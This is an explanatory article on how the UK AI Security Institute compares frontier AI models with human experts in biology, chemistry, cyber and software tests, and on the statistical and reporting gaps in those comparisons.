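# Human expert baselines in the UK AI Security Institute's reporting of AI capabilities

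## The institute's tests and the three ways people serve as a yardstick

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, for abilities that affect national security and public safety. These include answering hard questions in biology and chemistry, breaking into computer systems, and carrying out long software jobs without supervision. The government founded it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it in February 2025. On its home page, AISI describes itself as the first state-backed organisation dedicated to making advanced AI safe, secure and beneficial.

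When the institute tells the public how capable these models are, it often compares them with people. It reports, for instance, that models outscore PhD holders on biology questions, or complete a hacking task that would normally require ten years of professional experience. The broadest collection of such comparisons is AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of 18 December 2025 (the Trends Report), which pools two years of work on more than 30 models. The comparisons come from three different procedures, although they look similar on the page. People took the same test as the models in only one of the three.

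### Access to the models

Developers let the institute query their models through an API (a connection through which one program sends requests to another), sometimes before public release and sometimes with different safeguards from those on the public version. AISI acknowledges that it often cannot fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular purpose), does not use as much computing power on each answer as it could, and does not always build custom software to improve the model's performance. For these reasons, it thinks it may be underestimating what models can do, particularly in the hands of an adversary. In comparisons with people, these limits make the model's score more likely to be too low than too high.

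Access before release is also voluntary, and in autumn 2026 it looked fragile. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, reports in September said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. The institute wrote that month that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that testing of the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, was under way. A group of experts needs to sit a test only once for the institute to have a human score. The institute can compare that score with new results from models already in public use, including open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download, but it needs the developer's consent to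 score a closed model before its release.

### The kinds of test

Most of the institute's claims about biology and chemistry come from sets of open-ended questions with written marking guidance. The institute has a private set for each subject, each with over 280 questions on experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of computational tools and general knowledge. The model being tested writes an answer, and a language model grades it.

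In protocol tasks, which the institute calls long-form tasks, the model writes step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure, and language-model judges score the result from 1 to 10. A score below five means at least one essential component is missing. The institute then tested selected protocols in a laboratory to see whether the scores reflected how well the protocols worked.

The cyber security tasks are often capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to solve a security puzzle to reach a short string of text, the flag, somewhere in a computer system. A program can then mark each attempt right or wrong. A cyber range is a larger test, a simulated network in which the model has to find several flags that together make up one long attack. In December 2025, AISI reported results for three of the nine flags on one of its ranges. Models were increasingly able to get the easiest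 of the three but seldom got the other two. The institute also sets models ordinary software engineering jobs to see how long a piece of work they can finish alone.

An uplift study tests people. One group has an AI model, another has only the internet, and the researchers compare how well the two groups do. The difference measures how much the model helps, whereas the other tests measure how well the model performs by itself.

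### Why compare with people at all

A minister could do little with a bare score, such as 61% on the institute's biology questions, without knowing how hard the questions are. Outsiders can't judge that for themselves, because the question sets are private and the institute withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. The same score can also mean different things on different tests. Experts averaged 38% on the biology set, 48% on the chemistry set, and 42%, 48% and 64% on three sets of questions about laboratory images. A model that scored 50% on all five would beat the experts' average on four of them and fall well below it on the last.

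Put the experts' 38% next to the 61% and the number starts to mean something. (The 61% is not made up. It is roughly what the best biology result in the Trends Report works out to, given a lead of 60% over the experts.)

The institute wrote the Trends Report for the public and policymakers. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, a blog post published the same day, AISI said it had previously shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, but the pace of progress had persuaded it that the public needed them too. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) promised an accessible summary that would cut through hype and inform policy decisions. The government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, spoke of "putting hard numbers behind a discussion" too often driven by speculation.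 None of these documents argues for using people as the yardstick over alternatives such as last year's models. The choice makes sense for this audience, though, because nearly all ministers have some idea what a doctorate or a decade in a trade involves, while few know what a capture-the-flag challenge is.

Human baselines also bear on AISI's worry that the barriers that have kept risky research in the hands of trained specialists are eroding. If scarce expertise has been limiting misuse, then how a model compares with an expert is more relevant than any percentage score. Whether that comparison indicates the risk of misuse is a separate and harder question.

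The institute's measurements in human units also reach the press and politicians. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (December 2026) traced the Prime Minister's warning to MPs about a "dangerous tipping point" to the institute's research on task length. In that research, the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete alone was at first doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 every five months or less.

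### Three yardsticks under one word

The three procedures, with a headline claim from the Trends Report for each:

| What the model is compared with | Subject | Headline claim, December 2025 | Source of the human figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score people obtained on the same test | Biology and chemistry | Models exceed the expert baseline on open-ended questions by up to 60% | PhD holders or equivalent professionals answered the questions |
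| The experience a task should require | Cyber | In 2025 a model first completed expert-level tasks, which typically require over ten years' experience | The institute's own scale of task difficulty |
| The time an expert would take | Cyber and software | The length of cyber tasks that models complete unassisted doubles roughly every eight months | Experts' estimates of how long each task would take |

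Only the biology and chemistry claim rests on people sitting the test. The institute calls the result an expert baseline, meaning the score that a group of qualified people obtained, which is then compared with the model's score. Like any measurement, it can go wrong if there are too few people, the wrong people are chosen, or the marking is careless. Its advantage is that it could have come out differently. If the PhD holders had averaged 70% on the biology questions, they would have outscored the best model and there would have been no headline claim to make.

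The cyber levels do not have this property. The institute sorts its tasks into four levels (technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert) according to the skill and experience a person would need to complete them. These labels may well be good judgements by people who know the field, but AISI describes no trial in which professionals of each grade attempted the tasks. If graduates could solve some of the expert tasks, or if professionals with ten years' experience regularly failed them, the published procedure would not reveal it. A model that completes an expert-level task has therefore solved something specialists consider very hard, but it has not necessarily outperformed any specialist.

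Task times are also estimates, based on experts' judgments of how long each software or cyber task would take a human expert. For cyber, the institute then used a method from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to work out the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Unlike the other yardsticks, hours are a natural unit, so one can measure how long it takes for task length to double. That is probably why the eight-month figure is the one people quote. The software results use the time estimates more simply. On tasks that would take a person at least an hour, the best models succeeded less than 5% of the time in late 2023 and more than 40% of the time by mid-2025.

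The Trends Report presents these yardsticks close together. Its opening chart places cyber levels beside biology and chemistry results, and the summary above the chart moves from expert baselines to doubling times in a single sentence. "Expert" can mean a scientist who answered questions, a hypothetical veteran used in the difficulty scale, or a professional whose working speed someone has estimated. Readers who assume that "expert-level" in cyber means the same as "above the expert baseline" in biology will think the cyber claim has evidence that it lacks.

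In biology, AISI lists protocol writing among the milestones where models now outperform PhD-level experts. Its fuller account of the protocol tasks explains the 1-to-10 scale and the laboratory checks but gives no numerical expert score, although AISI does give one for the question sets. The published evidence that models can write workable protocols is therefore easier to assess than the claim that they write better ones than scientists do.

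### From May 2024 to the Trends Report

The institute has used all three yardsticks since its first technical results. On 20 May 2024 it reported on five publicly available language models, identified only by colour names (AISI, 2024). For the biology and chemistry part, experts wrote over 600 private questions on basic biology, advanced biology, advanced chemistry, and the automation of biology with laboratory robots. They wrote some as a novice looking for help might, misconceptions included, and others as a specialist trying to save time might. Models and people answered in free text, so neither could guess from a list of options.

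The human experts in that comparison had PhDs or relevant work experience, and they worked under fairly generous conditions. They knew the question format, could search the web, and had up to an hour for each question. Few experts took part. Two answered each basic biology question, three answered each question in chemistry and automation, and eleven split the advanced biology questions between them. Most models performed about as well as the experts on average, though the Yellow model gave incomplete or partial answers more often and the Green model was marginally weaker. Results varied considerably by topic. The Purple model beat the experts at proposing ideas in advanced biology, while models sometimes invented functions that do not exist in code for laboratory robots.

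In May 2024, AISI judged the difficulty of cyber challenges by their intended audience. It used 83 public challenges for high-school students and 12 for university students, plus ten private ones of its own to check that models had not seen the solutions in training. The strongest models solved more than half of the high-school set and almost none of the university set. For software tasks, AISI already measured difficulty by the time an expert engineer would need. The two best models completed between 20% and 40% of the tasks under an hour and none of the long ones, which could take a person four to twenty hours.

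Over the following months AISI turned to testing models before their public release, and by October 2024 it had conducted several such tests. It then published two with the US AI Safety Institute, with which it had agreed in April to test models jointly. AISI dates the test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 19 November 2024 and the test of OpenAI's o1 to 18 December. Both publications named the model and its maker. That autumn AISI also published posts on how it builds its question-answer sets and protocol tasks, and these posts remain the main public guide to its methods in biology and chemistry.

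The Trends Report appeared exactly a year after the o1 results and again left models unnamed. It covers models released between 2022 and October 2025, and the institute kept them anonymous because it wanted to show trends, not rank developers. That aim is reasonable, but anonymity makes the human comparisons harder to check, since outsiders cannot match a point on a chart with what the developer reported about the same model. By then, the cyber scale had also changed from student competitions to years of professional experience, which sounds closer to the real world but is harder to verify.

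The two publications differ slightly on when models caught up with biologists. In May 2024, AISI described most of the five models it covered as about level with the experts. In December 2025, it dated the first model to outperform biology PhDs to the beginning of 2024. Both accounts may be right, because the later charts place models by release date and follow the best model so far, while the earlier post described five models together. The question sets may also not be the same. When models "passed the experts" therefore depends on which questions and which model are meant.

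In December 2025 the institute said it aimed to publish regular editions, but as of late November 2026 its blog listed no second one. Its 2026 posts assessing the capabilities of individual models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, cover cyber security. The December 2025 figures are still the current ones for biology and chemistry, where people did take the test.

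## Who the experts are and how their scores are obtained

In autumn 2024, two of the institute's researchers, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, explained in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* how the institute obtains the human scores for its question sets. They describe its general practice but give no details of the people behind any particular score. The only source for those details is the Trends Report, which has very few.

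### Writing the questions and the marking guidance

The institute starts from a risk model, an account of who might cause harm and what that person would need to find out. Ideally the risk models would come before the questions, but Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen write that in practice the two developed together. Results on early question sets pointed to areas that deserved closer study, which led to new questions.

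As in May 2024, each question should sound like the person who would ask it, and a specialist's question may combine two fields of research. Writers often produce questions that sound like an exam paper, which the institute considers a fault. They also try to avoid questions that a simple web search would answer or that may have appeared in a model's training data.

The expert plays an adviser who receives one written question from a stranger and sends back one written answer, typically of 100 to 400 words. The expert can't ask what the person has already tried, which is probably the first thing most scientists would do. The baseline therefore estimates the quality of an expert's one-off written advice, which is less useful than help from an expert working alongside the person.

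Each question comes with guidance on what makes an answer correct, partly correct or incorrect. Small errors in the wording of either can make the marks inaccurate. If an answer must mention two of five listed points to pass, the question has to ask for two. If the question asks only for the name of the prime minister, the guidance shouldn't mention the date of the last election, or the marker may take marks off a correct answer for leaving it out. The institute usually runs two or three rounds in which people, AI systems or both answer the draft questions, and the writers then revise the questions and guidance together. An answer that is hard to mark is a sign that the guidance needs revising.

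These rounds make the marking more consistent, but they also fit the guidance to the kinds of answer seen during drafting. If AI systems supplied most of the trial answers, the guidance would be less likely to cover an unusual but correct human answer. The institute does not report what share of the trial answers came from AI systems.

### Choosing, paying and counting the people

The same question set can have several human baselines, because the institute can recruit specialists or novices, allow or forbid web searches, and vary the time limit. Specialists with ample time and web access come close to the upper limit of what people can do, while novices with little time better indicate how an ordinary user would manage without AI. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen advise choosing the baseline with the people who will use the results, so that everyone agrees in advance whether a model that beats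 that group would be a cause for concern.

AISI publishes only expert baselines for its question sets, so readers cannot tell how far the experts' 38% in biology is above what a determined amateur with a search engine would score. If the amateur would score 30% rather than 10%, the questions hardly separate specialists from everyone else, and a model's beating the experts means less.

The institute found that when it paid a base rate for each answer plus a bonus for each correct one, some people typed a brief wrong answer to questions that looked too hard and moved on. If the base rate and the bonus were £10 each (invented figures), someone with a one-in-five chance of getting a hard question right could expect £12 for forty minutes' thought, or £10 for one minute's typing. To discourage this, the institute works with people it has known for a long time and, in large experiments, asks colleagues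 how they would cheat the payment scheme.

Paying experts by the hour removes most of the temptation to rush. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, includes a fictional example of good disclosure in which experts earn $200 an hour plus a bonus that rises with their overall score. The institute has not published how it paid experts for the baselines in the Trends Report.

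Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen recommend using a power calculation to work out how many participants a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. Small groups give imprecise averages because experts' scores vary. If individual scores had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the 95% confidence interval around the average would extend about 25 points either way with three experts and about six with twelve. This is a practical concern for the institute's May 2024 results, which relied on two or three people per question in most subjects.

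Wei and colleagues published a checklist in 2025, *Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations*. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) lists it as guidance alongside STREAM. McCaslin and colleagues draw on it heavily, citing its finding that small, noisy human samples are a frequent problem in AI testing and its advice to set the sample size by power calculation. They also cite its warning that evaluators sometimes shorten the test for human participants to cut costs, which makes the scores harder to compare.

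### The automated grader

Specialists are too slow and too expensive to mark every answer, so the institute has a language model do it. In the example prompt that Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen reproduce, the grader receives the question, the guidance and an answer by "a scientist", a wording that doesn't reveal whether a person or a model wrote it. The grader works through the answer step by step and awards one of four marks: fully correct, partly correct, incorrect (which includes critically misleading answers), or no answer (which includes refusals and answers that hedge on safety or legal grounds).

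The grader must treat the guidance as exhaustive. It should accept synonyms and longer wordings with the same meaning, but it may not use outside knowledge. An answer that contains none of the listed points is marked wrong. This keeps a language model from making up chemistry while marking, but a good answer the question writers hadn't thought of gets no credit. The institute doesn't say how much a partly correct answer adds to a percentage such as 38%.

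To find out how reliable the grader is, the institute has human experts, typically with PhDs in the relevant discipline, mark a sample of the same answers. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement that chance alone would produce)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The measure suits marks that have an order, because it can count confusing "correct" with "incorrect" as a worse disagreement than confusing "correct" with "partly correct". For its finished question sets, the institute typically finds values between 0.75 and 0.90, depending on whose answers the grader is marking, which means disagreement is between a tenth and a quarter of the chance level. Researchers often ask for at least 0.80, so the upper part of the range is good and the lower end is tolerable. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen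 do not say where in this range the human answers fall.

Random marking errors alone would not give models a lead over humans, because they shrink the gap between scores. If a grader flipped one mark in ten, in either direction, true scores of 40% and 60% would come out as 42% and 58%. A grader that is harder on people than on models could give models a false lead, so the institute checks for this separately. It compares the share of answers that human experts mark as correct with the share that the grader marks as correct, and looks at whether the difference is the same for human and machine answers. By autumn 2024 it had found no sign that graders favoured their own outputs. However, McCaslin and colleagues cite other research in which automated graders recognised answers from their own model family and scored them more favourably, so the question remains open.

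When a new model is much more capable than earlier ones or comes from an unfamiliar family, the institute generally rechecks the grader by having experts mark about 50 of the new model's answers per question set. A sample of that size is enough to catch severe grading problems but could easily miss a bias of a few percentage points. A three-point bias against human answers would be enough to turn a human score of 41% into the published 38%.

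By December 2025, AISI had changed its grading somewhat. It describes using "a set of LLM judges" (large language models) for its troubleshooting questions and says that validating such graders remains a significant focus. It does not say whether the new judges also re-marked the older human answers. If they didn't, different judges may have graded the people and the models.

### The published scores

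AISI gives seven human scores for biology and chemistry in the Trends Report:

| Test | Expert score | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 38% | 10 |
| Chemistry questions | 48% | 10 |
| Biology troubleshooting (part of the biology questions) | 44% | 10 |
| Chemistry troubleshooting (part of the chemistry questions) | 38% | 10 |
| Images, task A (bacteriology) | 42% | 20 |
| Images, task B (virology) | 48% | 20 |
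| Images, task C (bacteriology) | 64% | 20 |

The troubleshooting questions are about experiments that have gone wrong. Biologists scored 44% on them, against 38% on the biology set as a whole, while chemists scored 38%, against 48% on the chemistry set as a whole. The parts may differ in difficulty, so these scores are not evidence that the biologists were better scientists than the chemists.

The institute designed the questions to be difficult, so a score as low as 38% is no surprise. The score would also be lower if experts worked outside their own speciality, if the guidance was strict, or if people gave up too soon. To tell which of these mattered, a reader would need to know who the experts were and how they worked.

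AISI describes its biology experts as PhD holders in relevant topics in its main text and as PhD-level experts in its headings. Only the caption to the chart of question scores gives more detail. There, the definition also includes "equivalent professionals", such as someone with four or more years in biosecurity policy. Such a person may know a great deal about dangerous pathogens and the rules that govern them, but the question sets also cover laboratory techniques and the output of computational tools, and there is no particular reason why a policy specialist should be good at those. AISI does not say how many of the group came from policy. One in twenty would make little difference, but if it was half, "PhD-level" is a misleading label for the biology baseline.

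"Relevant" is also vague. A virologist has a relevant doctorate for a set of biology questions but may still be guessing on those about plant genetics or statistics software. In May 2024 eleven experts shared the advanced biology questions between them, which would at least have allowed each to answer in their own field. AISI gives even less information about the image tasks. It compares the models' earlier answers with what a PhD student in a relevant lab could offer and calls the baseline an expert one, but does not describe the people who set it.

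### Different conditions for people and models

People and models answered the same questions under different conditions.

The institute builds prompts for each model with worked examples from a training set, tries out techniques on a second set, and then scores the model on held-out questions. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen tune each model separately, because what helps one may do little for another. The institute describes no similar preparation for people, although participants in May 2024 knew the question format. This difference favours the models, because a worked example also shows what a marker rewards, and a scientist who has never seen one may leave out a point that seems too obvious to mention.

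Repeated attempts mostly don't give a model an advantage, because the institute averages its marks over them (typically five attempts in 2024, ten or twenty in the Trends Report). Averaging makes the score steadier but, on the whole, no higher than that of a single attempt. Counting the best of ten attempts would raise the model's score a great deal. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen think that counting the best might suit some risk models, provided the gain came from better answers and not from the model happening to please the grader.

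In May 2024 the experts could search the web. If the later baselines also allowed this, and the models had to answer from memory, the experts had an advantage. A participant with a browser can also use a chatbot, and the "human" score would then partly reflect the chatbot's answers. In their fictional disclosure, McCaslin and colleagues let the experts use the internet but not AI tools. AISI does not say whether experts in the later baselines had web access, or whether participants could use AI tools.

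Time probably also favours the models, though less than one might think. A model that writes 300 words in a few seconds never runs out of time, while a person answering several dozen hard questions gets tired. But the limit in May 2024 was an hour per question, and few people would need all of it. Pay matters more, because the institute has seen people stop trying on one question when the next would earn them more, which models don't do.

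Refusals count against the models. A model trained to avoid dangerous topics may decline a question it could have answered, and the grader then records no answer. For this reason, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen often look at both the share correct among all questions and the share correct among those the model attempted. A scientist can also decline a question on ethical grounds, which is likewise recorded as no answer.

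These differences do not fully cancel out, and nobody outside the institute can quantify them. Low effort and questions outside the expert's own field seem the most serious, because both lower the human score and could do so by a lot. On the biology questions, the best model led the experts by about 23 percentage points. Experts skipping a third of the questions might account for a gap that large, but slightly unfair marking or a missing worked example hardly would.

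### The Trends Report against a reporting standard

STREAM offers a way to check what the institute has disclosed. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. They intended it mainly for the reports that AI developers publish with new models, but they count government institutes' publications among such reports. STREAM assesses how well a test is reported, not how good the test is, so a gap in the Trends Report doesn't mean that the institute did the work badly. The Trends Report is also a summary for a general audience, so it serves a different purpose from a developer's model report.

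The standard has three items on human baselines, each with a minimum requirement and a further list of requirements for full credit. The information has to be in the report itself, even if the evaluator has published it elsewhere. The table compares the chemistry and biology pages and the appendix of the Trends Report, in both the PDF and web versions, with each part of these items.

| What the standard requires | Level | What AISI discloses | Verdict |
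|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | Minimum | Nothing | Missing |
| Qualifications | Minimum | PhD or equivalent in biology or chemistry for the question sets; no description for the image tasks | Partly given |
| Recruitment and likely bias | Full credit | Nothing | Missing |
| Summary score | Minimum | A percentage for each of the seven tests | Given |
| Uncertainty of the score and reason for the choice of statistic | Full credit | Error bars for models only | Missing |
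| Differences between the people's test and the models' | Full credit | Nothing | Missing |
| Time allowed and resources such as web access | Minimum | Nothing | Missing |
| Incentives and time actually spent | Full credit | Nothing | Missing |

Under the standard's rules a report partially satisfies an item only if it meets the whole of the minimum. The Trends Report does so for one of the three, the item on scores. It fails the item on who took part, for want of a number, and the item on testing conditions. (The protocol tasks would fail all three, since AISI gives no expert score for them at all.)

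The lack of error bars on the expert scores harms the headline figures more than any other gap in the reporting. AISI calculates error bars for the models from the spread of their results across tasks, and warns readers not to read too much into small differences. The charts show the expert score as a flat dashed line. People and models answered the same questions, so some of the luck in the choice of questions affects both. The charts leave out the luck in the choice of people, which affects only the human score.

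Developers' reports also have gaps. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts marked most of the tests independently, all three authors settled the disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object. Seven of the 23 criteria were unmet in all three reports, including the one on providing an example question.

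Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human scores from published sources, the model was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the others. They also pointed out a flaw in their own chart, which was that on a virology test the experts had to pick every correct option while the model had to pick only one. OpenAI's o3 and its older o1 both scored 59% on the easier version of that test, but 44% and 35% on the harder one. The standard has a line about differences between the human and model tests because anyone comparing their scores needs to know that both took the same version.

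### What the joint reports of 2024 disclose

The institute withheld its biology findings from the two technical reports it published with the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), so the reports' human comparisons in biology come from US AISI. US AISI used five of the eight categories in LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of 1,967 multiple-choice questions on practical biology. The benchmark's creators had already collected answers from PhD-level experts.

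In their report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI explain how the American team made the human and model scores comparable. The experts had been able to use outside tools on the questions about DNA sequences and cloning, so the team gave the models a programming environment with biology software for those categories. The experts could also skip questions, while the models had to choose an answer, so the team gave each skipped question the expected score from a random guess, which is a quarter of a mark when there are four options. With these adjustments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better than the experts on sequences, about as well on reading tables, and significantly worse on cloning, laboratory protocols and figures.

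A model's standing against experts can depend heavily on how it is tested. On the 33 cloning questions, o1 scored below the experts, even with tools, but it matched the same expert score when the American team ran each question 20 times and took the most frequent answer (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The team also rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that models had to write their own answers. Scores generally fell, in part because o1 was sometimes off by one (380 where the key had 379). Multiple choice had been helping the models, which supports the British institute's preference for open questions.

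Both reports also caution that the two institutes spent far less on each model than it would have cost to have a person do the same tasks, so the results may understate what the models could do with a comparable budget.

The joint reports meet the standard better than the Trends Report in one respect, because they disclose how the human and model tests differed and what the team did about it. Like the Trends Report, they omit how many experts took part, how they were recruited and what they were paid. Readers can look for these details in the published work behind LAB-Bench, but there is no comparable source for the institute's private question sets.

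### Whether secrecy explains the gaps

AISI says it withholds detail to prevent misuse, which is a good reason not to publish the questions themselves. A set of hard questions about dangerous biology, with marking guidance, would help people with harmful aims learn the subject, and developers might accidentally train on it. Preventing misuse could also justify withholding the names of the image tasks, which AISI labels only A, B and C.

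Security concerns do not seem to justify withholding the number of participants. Knowing how many biologists took a test, how long they had per question, or whether they could use a search engine would not help anyone make a weapon. In May 2024 the institute published all three details for private questions in the same fields. Recruitment is a little more delicate, because a detailed description of a small group of specialists might identify them. In the comparable case of human markers, McCaslin and colleagues let evaluators leave out anything likely to identify individuals, and a description such as "through a university network and a professional society" would identify no one.

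More likely, the Trends Report leaves out details about the human participants because it is a short report for a broad public. But its appendix includes the formula for the models' error bars, and three or four lines there on the participants would have met the minimum on every item.

If a detail really is sensitive, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the evaluator leave it out of the public report, show it to an independent body, and publish a statement from that body. Reed and colleagues accepted such statements in place of the missing detail when they graded the three developers. McCaslin and colleagues suggest a government AI safety or security institute as the independent body. AISI can do this for a company, but for its own baselines it would need someone else, such as a counterpart abroad or a university group with the right clearance.

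## What "above the expert baseline" means in numbers and in words

In biology and chemistry, AISI usually reports how far models are ahead of or behind the experts, rather than the models' own scores. On the biology questions, the reported figure was −0.4 in 2022 and +0.6 in 2025. On troubleshooting, the best models scored "almost 90%" higher than the experts. AISI doesn't give the formula behind these figures, but only one formula fits them.

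### Turning a lead back into a score

Suppose the leads were in percentage points. The 2022 models would then have scored 40 points below the experts' 38%, which is −2%, and the best troubleshooting models would have scored more than 130%. Both are impossible. The figures work only as a ratio, the relative score:

relative score = (model's score − expert baseline) ÷ expert baseline

On this reading, the 2022 models scored about 23%, or 0.6 times the experts' 38%. AISI's charts also fit this reading, because they show the experts' score as a line at 1.0 and plot each model's score as a multiple of it.

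The headline figures of December 2025 convert in the same way. On the biology questions, a lead of 60% over a baseline of 38% gives the best models a score of 1.6 × 38%, or about 61%, which is 23 percentage points higher. On troubleshooting, a lead of almost 90% over the biologists' 44% gives about 83%, which is 39 points higher.

The 60% is relative to the 38% baseline, so the model scores about 61%. It is easy to misread the 60% as the model's own score, which is close to it only by coincidence, or as percentage points to add to 38%, which would give 98% and wrongly suggest that the model hardly ever makes mistakes.

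These percentages are average marks, and the grader can award partial credit, so the size of the lead depends on how much a partly correct answer is worth. In an invented example, the experts get 30% of the answers fully right and 16% partly right, and the model gets 50% and 22%. If a partly correct answer earns half a mark, the scores are 38% and 61%, so the model scores about 60% higher. That lead rises to 67% if a partly correct answer earns nothing and falls to 57% if it earns a full mark. The value of a partly correct answer therefore has a fairly small effect on the lead, at least when both sides have a similar share of such answers.

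One chart in the Trends Report doesn't follow the formula. For protocol writing, AISI puts the experts at zero on an axis that runs from −4 to 6, but a relative score can't fall below −1, which is the score of a model that gets nothing right. The unit is most likely points on the 1-to-10 scale that the judges use. A model at 2 on that chart would then be two points ahead of the experts, while a model at 2 on the troubleshooting chart would have three times their score.

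### Why the same lead can mean different things

A model can't score more than 100%, so the largest lead it can reach depends on how well the experts did:

highest possible lead = (100% − expert baseline) ÷ expert baseline

| Expert baseline | Tests in the Trends Report | Highest possible lead | Score a model needs for a lead of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | Biology questions, chemistry troubleshooting | +163% | 57% |
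| 42% | Images, task A | +138% | 63% |
| 44% | Biology troubleshooting | +127% | 66% |
| 48% | Chemistry questions, images task B | +108% | 72% |
| 64% | Images, task C | +56% | 96% |

A 50% lead over the experts is a moderate result on the biology questions but a nearly perfect one on image task C, where even a perfect score would be less than 60% above the expert baseline. A small lead on task C may therefore reflect a better performance than a large lead on another task.

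The comparison between biology and chemistry has the same problem. AISI describes the best models as 0.6 ahead in biology, with chemistry "quickly catching up". But a model that scored 61% on both sets of questions would be 60% ahead of the biologists and only 27% ahead of the chemists, because the chemists scored higher on their questions than the biologists did on theirs. The model would have to score 77% in chemistry to match its biology lead. Some of the gap between the two subjects therefore comes from differences between the groups of experts or the sets of questions, rather than from how much chemistry the models know.

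A lead can also be expressed as the share of the experts' lost marks that the model gained, which avoids the shifting ceiling. On the biology questions, the experts lost 62 marks in every hundred and the best model scored 23 more than they did, or 37% of the lost marks. On biology troubleshooting, they lost 56 and the best model scored about 39 more, or 70%. The second lead is about one and a half times the first in the published figures (60% and almost 90%), but nearly twice the first by this measure. Neither measure is the correct one, but the ratio that AISI uses makes models look better when experts do badly, because it divides by the experts' low score.

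The ceiling on scores has also been an issue for other evaluators. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, examines a trial in which Anthropic measured how much Claude Opus 4 helped people with a written planning task. Participants with only internet access scored 25%. Anthropic's threshold for "significant additional risk" was five times that, or 125%. Ho and Berg noted that this could make sense if scores could exceed 100%, but Anthropic's document didn't give the range.

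### The margin of error on the baseline

AISI's charts have error bars, and its appendix explains how it calculates them. For each question, AISI works out the model's success rate over ten attempts, so three successes count as 0.3. It then divides the standard deviation of these rates (a measure of how much they vary from question to question) by the square root of the number of questions. The result is the standard error, which indicates how much the model's average might have changed if AISI had written a different set of questions of the same kind.

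This error is small with more than 280 questions. A rate between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most about 0.5, so the standard error is at most 0.5 ÷ √280, or three percentage points. Even at that maximum, a model's score of 61% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 67%, which puts its lead between about +45% and +75%.

AISI mentions that the formula treats every question as independent. Questions about the same technique are not quite independent, because a model that understands the technique will tend to get them all right. If the 280 questions came in groups of four, and a model always got all four right or all four wrong, there would in effect be only 70 questions, and the error bars should be twice as long. AISI doesn't say how much its questions overlap.

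All this concerns the model's score, which is the numerator. AISI treats the denominator, the experts' 38%, as if it were exact. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 experts took the test and averaged 38%, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. The standard error of the average would be 12 ÷ √20, or 2.7 points, and the 95% interval would run from about 33% to 43%. If the model's score were exactly 61%, its relative lead would be about 41% over the top of that interval and about 86% over the bottom. The published "+60%" would be one point in that wide range, which extends further above it than below.

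Even the lower end of that range is a big lead, so with 20 experts it would be safe to say that the best models outscore the average expert on these questions, though the size of the lead would be uncertain. With only three experts, as on some of the 2024 tests, it would not be safe to say that the model was ahead at all.

Uncertainty in the baseline affects the dates more. AISI reports that models began to pass the biology baseline in the first quarter of 2024 and the chemistry baseline in the third. These dates are the same in ratios or percentage points, but they depend on the experts' baseline score. Biology scores rose from about 23% to about 61% in roughly three years, or 13 points a year if progress was steady. At that pace, a five-point error in the baseline would move the date when models passed it by about five months in either direction. That is nearly as long as the gap between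 the two dates, so the finding that models caught up in biology first could be due to a slightly weak group of biologists or a slightly strong group of chemists.

The image task results are even more sensitive to uncertainty in the expert baseline. A model first passed the experts on these tasks in the second quarter of 2025, and on only two of the three. Because the baseline's precision is unknown, a narrow lead over it is weak evidence that the model is better than the experts, though it does suggest the two are now close.

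### The average expert, the best expert and a team

The baseline is an average, so about half of the experts will have scored above it. Someone who reads that a model "outperforms PhD-level experts" may think it outperforms all of them. The gap between the average and the top score depends on how much the experts vary, and AISI publishes neither the spread of their scores nor the highest one.

If the scores of the 20 people in the invented group follow a bell curve around 38% with a standard deviation of 12 points, the best of them will on average score about 60%. The model at 61% would then be 60% ahead of the average expert but only about level with the best one. The best of five people would on average score about 52% and the best of a hundred about 68%, so "better than every expert we tested" is a harder standard to meet when an evaluator has tested more people. The average doesn't tend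 to rise with group size, which is one good reason to report it.

The second reason is that comparing the strongest model so far with an ordinary expert, as AISI's charts do, is uneven but roughly matches the choice people face. Someone who wants advice on an experiment can usually reach an expert, though seldom the best one in the country, while anyone who wants a model's advice can choose the best model on the market. On troubleshooting, the claim doesn't depend on the strongest model alone, since AISI reports that by December 2025 every frontier model it tested was ahead of the experts.

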